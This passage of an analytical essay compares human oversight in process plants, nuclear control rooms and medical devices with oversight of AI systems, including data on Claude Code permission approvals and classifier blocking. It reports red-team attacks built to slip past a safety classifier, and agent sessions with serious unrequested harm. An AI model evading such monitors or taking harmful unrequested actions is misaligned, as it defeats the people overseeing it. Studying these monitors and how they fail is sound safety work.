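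The official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, with two operators to handle them:

- 11 minutes is 660 seconds, and 660 ÷ 275 = 2.4 seconds per alarm.
- If the two operators split the alarms perfectly, each had 4.8 seconds per alarm.
- At that rate, each operator would get 125 alarms in 10 minutes, more than 12 times the usual threshold for a flood.

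In those few seconds, an operator would have had to read the alarm, decide whether it mattered and act. If each alarm had taken one minute to handle, the two operators would have had about 2.3 hours of work to do in 11 minutes. EEMUA 191, first published five years later, describes more than 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after a plant upset as excessive and likely to make operators abandon the alarm system.

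HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the screens did not give them the overview they needed. Greater attentiveness would not have solved these problems. A display comparing the flow of liquid into and out of the vessel could have pointed to the shut valve. HSE also found that the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences.

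### A tenfold limit on credit for people

Engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as one of several layers of protection against an accident. Under IEC 61511, the main functional-safety standard for process plants, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that relies on the ordinary control system. Most alarms come from that system, so companies usually assume the operator's response will fail at least one time in ten.

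Suppose a faulty level control would cause a tank to overflow once every 10 years. If an alarm is credited with a tenfold reduction, the estimate becomes once every 100 years. If the company's target is once every 10,000 years, it needs another hundredfold reduction from other protection, such as an automatic shutoff.

The company has to justify even the tenfold credit. It must show that:

- the alarm is independent of the fault, since a level alarm is useless if it shares a broken sensor with the level control;
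- the operator has a clear instruction for an action that will prevent the accident;
- a trained person is always available to carry it out;
- there is enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, and for the plant to respond;
- the company regularly tests the alarm and trains its operators in the response.

Time is often the hardest of these to establish. If an alarm sounds 15 minutes before a tank overflows, and it takes 6 minutes to reach a valve and 3 to close it, the operator has the remaining 6 minutes to notice and diagnose the problem. That may be enough on a quiet shift, but at the Milford Haven rate, about 150 other alarms would arrive in that time.

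The alarm has to work, and the operator has to respond correctly. If the alarm fails 5% of the time and the operator fails 8% of the time, the combined failure rate is 12.6% (1 − 0.95 × 0.92). The company could then justify only about an eightfold risk reduction, although each part seems good enough by itself.

A company that claims an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold has to build and maintain it as a dedicated safety system. EEMUA 191 advises against claiming more than a hundredfold reduction for any operator action, however simple.

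A fixed ceiling is crude, because it can give the same credit to an operator with an hour to close one valve as to one with 10 minutes to make a difficult diagnosis. But it stops analysts from making a design look safe by assuming near-perfect operators. It also keeps the claimed success rate low enough to test. To show with 95% confidence that crews succeed at least 90% of the time, they would need 29 successful responses in a row. Showing the 99% that the FAA assumed for 737 MAX crews would take about 300.

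### Alert crews and quiet shifts

Crews in a simulator know that they are being tested, and the NRC accepts that this may lead them to try harder or to give the testers the result they seem to want. Testers who expect the design to succeed may also give hints or score generously. The agency refers readers to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) for more on these biases. Standard instructions and scripted replies can make the testers more consistent, but crews still know they are being tested.

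A simulator also removes commercial pressure, because a test crew can shut down a simulated reactor without the expense of a real shutdown. The NRC lists the lack of conflict between production and safety as a possible limitation of validation tests. That conflict was relevant at Milford Haven, where, according to HSE, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Long quiet periods are even harder to reproduce. The NRC asks for scenarios in which crews monitor important automation and, as far as possible, for conditions associated with fatigue. A scenario with an uneventful first hour might reveal the early decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured. But it can't recreate the trust that builds over months of reliable automation, and the crew knows something will probably go wrong before the session ends.

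Defenders of simulator tests can reply that a failed test is still very informative. If a rested, recently trained crew that expects trouble cannot find a fault, a bored crew on a night shift is unlikely to do better. They can also point out that control rooms do not depend on constant watching, because alarms alert operators to problems. The crew's response after the alarm then matters most, and simulators test that well. This argument is a good one when a plant keeps its alarm rate low, but it does not apply to faults that trigger no alarm.

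Repeated simulator training also shows whether crews keep their skills, though it has the same problem that crews know they are being watched. A nuclear plant could hardly test crews on shift with false readings, the way airports test screeners with fake weapons, because operators who believed the readings might take a dangerous action on a live reactor.

Another approach is to design plants that need less from people. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers concentrate on the human actions that matter most to safety, and it anticipates reactors that need little or no human monitoring. A lighter review makes sense if such a plant stays safe with nobody watching. But if the plant still depends on one rare action, the operator may have waited years to perform it, and a simulator test with an alert crew would probably overstate the operator's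 readiness.

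## Applying these checks to human oversight of AI systems

Human oversight means having someone watch an AI system's outputs or actions and intervene when needed. Many AI systems rely on such a person, whose job resembles a control-room operator's. For example, a recruiter checks a ranking of job applicants, a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis, and a programmer approves a coding agent's commands before they run. The European Union will soon require human oversight for some systems, but regulators have not settled how a company should prove that its overseers notice mistakes.

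### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the overseers must be able to:

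- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 uses the word "effectively", but it lists only what overseers must be in a position to do. It sets no detection rate and prescribes no test. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without finding out whether reviewers catch wrong outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such requirements.

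The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce, because someone can know about the bias and still approve a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 200 cases a day will probably rely on the system more than one with 20, regardless of the advice in the manual.

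Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. If each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. But if a strong resemblance misleads them both, or one defers to the other, the combined miss rate could be close to 20%.

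The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It can organize its own staff as it chooses, and neither article limits how many cases one person may review.

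None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS lists late standards and guidance among the reasons for the delay.

Those standards turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications. If a company follows a harmonized standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The first harmonized standard for the Act, EN 18286, became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers quality management rather than oversight.

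The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until October 7. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. The testing clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to specify a test in nearly as much detail as Euro NCAP's driver monitoring protocol.

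### How the FDA tests users and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience testing how people use a product. Its 2016 guidance on human factors describes a validation test for medical devices, including software, in which representative users perform every critical task under realistic conditions. A task is critical if doing it wrong, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients. It sets no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to investigate every error and near miss and justify any risk that remains.

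Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. A mistake that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵). But if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, by the calculation used earlier for the 737 MAX crews.

To show whether users of AI software detect errors, this test must include some wrong outputs, and the manufacturer must treat catching them as a critical task. A nurse who reads an alert correctly shows that the display is clear, but not that she would notice if the alert were wrong.

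The FDA has also asked makers of some image-reading software for studies in which several clinicians read the same scans with and without it. These studies measure how well the clinician and the software work together, which is closer to the purpose of oversight. But the combined result can improve even when clinicians catch fewer of the tumors the software misses. Suppose clinicians alone find 80 of 100 tumors, including 8 of the 10 that the software misses. With the software, they find 88 of the 90 it marks but only 4 of the 10 it misses, so their total still rises to 92.

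Some software that advises doctors is exempt from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Like Article 14, this requires only that the person be able to check, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show that people do.

The closest existing regime for updates is the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorized in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. In the Autopilot recall, by contrast, NHTSA asked Tesla for its predictions only after most cars had received the update.

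These plans mostly concern the software's own accuracy. An update that makes a diagnostic program more accurate may also lead doctors to check it less, and a company would learn this only if its plan included tests with users.

| Rule | What the company has to show | Does it require evidence that overseers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Not expressly |
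| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Draft European oversight standard | Includes a clause on testing for automation bias | Possibly, once final |
| FDA human-factors validation | Representative users can perform critical tasks | Only if catching an error is a critical task |
| FDA reader studies | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the software | Indirectly, through overall accuracy |
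| FDA change control plan | Updates meet criteria set in advance | Only if the plan includes tests with users |

### Doctors, recruiters and judges

Article 14 is based on the assumption that awareness of automation bias helps, and a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues offers some evidence. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on each by about 23 points. The errors therefore affected doctors despite their training. The training may still have reduced the effect, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

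Experience seems to help more, though not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least and most experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

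Overseers may also lose skill over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of these colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the drop, but the finding is still a reason not to treat one good test result as permanent.

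Some errors are almost impossible to see in a single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the system rejects women too often, however carefully they read her file. Someone has to compare the system's decisions across hundreds of applicants.

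Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analyzed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges received an algorithm's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessments did not significantly improve decisions on cash bail. This kind of trial can test whether a human overseer makes better decisions with an algorithm than without one. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how a detained person would have behaved if released.

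### Programmers who approve an agent's commands

The most detailed data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were safe.

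To measure detection, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the request did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

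Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth found a similar decline in his clock test, though the testers who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who click through them fastest.

Anthropic was comparing these testers with auto mode, an automated classifier that blocks risky commands, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial project and had no code of their own to lose, so programmers might do better on their own systems. But the detection rate would have to be several times higher before manual approval offered much protection.

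The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two is also informative:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

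Anthropic also reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because all of the sessions came from a pool that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. People who approve commands manually may do so because their work is riskier.

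Users respond differently when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who reject a plan probably want a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch problems. But the difference suggests that people read a plan more closely than one of many requests to run a command.

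### When output outgrows the reviewers

Workload can weaken oversight even when individual reviewers are careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

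| | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold, much more than their share did, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. For each of those 100 changes, there were about 3.1 in the later period, or 310 in total, and 32% of them, about 99, had no human review.

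He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security flaws and defects that surface later, and the study did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones, or the harm may not have appeared yet.

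The change in workload affected the whole company. Among code changes by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. The problem was that people had too many code changes of every kind to read, not that they trusted AI code too much to look at it.

### Comparison with cars and control rooms

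| | Driver of a Level 2 car | Control-room crew | Reviewer of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Visible hazard, such as a stopped truck | Alarm or odd reading, sometimes misleading | Plausible but wrong text, code or score |
| Time to respond | Seconds | Often minutes to hours | Seconds to days |
| Common proxies for attention | Gaze, steering force | Task times, questions about the plant | Clicks, comments, reading time |
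| Workload | One road at a time | Staffing tests and alarm targets | Can grow as fast as the AI produces output |
| Effect of an update | Changes to steering or warnings | New displays or tasks | New kinds of error |
| Testing with artificial errors | Simulator or closed track | Simulator | Possible during ordinary work |
| Who can order a fix | Vehicle safety authorities | Nuclear regulators, for nuclear plants | Depends on the use; often no specialist regulator |

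Gaze is an even weaker measure of a reviewer's attention than of a driver's. An eye tracker could confirm that someone looked at every line of a contract without showing whether they noticed that a date was wrong. The questions that testers ask nuclear crews are a better model. Before a reviewer approves a code change or a loan decision, a company could ask them to explain what the change does or which facts support the decision.

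Extra time also helps less when reviewers have many cases. A driver may have 5 seconds to avoid a truck, while a bank may have days to check a loan, but a reviewer with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has only 7 minutes for each, or 3.5 if the load doubles. An AI agent can run a destructive command faster than a person can read it, so oversight of such commands works only if the agent waits for approval.

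A model update can make the remaining errors harder for reviewers to notice. Drivers rarely face this problem, because a stopped truck looks the same after every software release. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes errors in 5% of its outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 100 errors get through in 10,000 outputs. An update cuts the error rate to 1%, but the remaining errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 30%. Now 70 get through, so the result is better even though oversight is much worse. If the update had cut the error rate only to 2%, with reviewers still catching 30%, 140 would have got through, more than before the update. A company that tested only the model would have considered either update an improvement.

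Authority to order a fix is also patchy. The FDA can act on medical software, and EU authorities will be able to require corrective action on high-risk systems once the rules apply. An ordinary coding agent generally falls outside the high-risk categories, so its developer mostly decides whether users get a warning, a classifier or nothing.

In some ways, AI oversight is much easier to study than driving. Software can log every output, every decision and the time between them, so researchers don't have to wait for a crash report. However, a log of clicks can't show what a reviewer understood. The AI Act also sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs, and comparing reviewers before and after an update may require a year of records.

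Evaluators can test reviewers' attention more directly with seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A company could mix wrong summaries or faulty code into a reviewer's ordinary work, as long as it removed every planted error before anyone acted on it. It would be unsafe to test ordinary commuters this way by putting a stopped truck in front of them to see whether they brake.

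Companies can also randomize a release. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the effects of new AI models from those of growing use, because both happened at the same time. The company could have separated them by giving each new model to a random half of its teams and comparing the halves. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch would take about 200 seeded errors in each group, or somewhat more because some reviewers are consistently better than others. Twenty reviewers per group could get through that many in a few weeks.

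### What 18 out of 20 shows

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A reviewer with a true rate of 68% would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and one with a true rate of 99% would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer.

That range is too wide for most decisions. If the AI system makes 50 similar errors a month, the reviewer might miss anywhere from 1 to 16 of them. If the reviewer had caught 180 out of 200 errors, the observed rate would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to 85–94%.

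A larger sample doesn't help if the seeded errors are unlike the real ones. People who write artificial errors tend to make them clear enough that everyone agrees they are wrong. Suppose half of the real errors are that clear and half are subtle, and the reviewer catches 90% of the clear ones and 40% of the subtle ones. A test using only clear errors would then show a catch rate of 90%, when the true rate is 65%. Reviewers, like airport screeners, may also search harder when errors are common, and planting 20 errors in 200 outputs could make errors ten times as common as they normally are. A test on a quiet day will miss the effect of workload, and errors copied from last year's model may no longer be typical.

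As with X-ray screening, the score also means little without a count of false alarms.

An evaluator can check the result against real errors by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers catch 90 real errors in a month and approve 4,000 outputs. Experts recheck 400 of the approved outputs and find 6 errors, which suggests about 60 in all 4,000. The reviewers therefore caught about 90 of 150 real errors, or 60%. The plausible range is wide, from 41% to 80%, but even 80% is well below the 90% from the seeded test. The experts will also miss some errors, so the true rate may be lower.

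### Validate the overseer, or rely on something else?

There is a good case that companies can validate human oversight and should be required to. Tests with seeded errors are cheap and safe, and Anthropic's experiment shows that a large test is practical. If a company tells a regulator that human review reduces a risk, the regulator can reasonably ask by how much. A bad result is also useful, because the company can then try giving reviewers fewer and larger decisions, shortening sessions or adding staff, and repeat the test.

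The same results also support a case against depending on human oversight. Process plants can usually claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an operator's response to an alarm. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which cut the risk by a factor of about 1.16 (1 ÷ 0.864). The classifier cut it by a factor of about 9, and the two together by 9.6. On those figures, a developer would do far better to improve the classifier, or to run the agent where it can't delete anything important, than to train users to read more carefully.

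But automated checks need validation too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

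Automated checks, like automatic brakes on trains, also work best against dangers that someone can define in advance. A classifier can block a command that deletes a database, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognizes an unfair rejection of a job applicant or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. Human approval therefore looks like a poor main defense for coding agents, and developers can replace much of it with automated checks. Hiring, lending and medicine often have no comparable automatic stop, so the regulator has more reason to demand a measured detection rate in those fields, and to treat a provider's claim of effective oversight as unproven until the provider has one.
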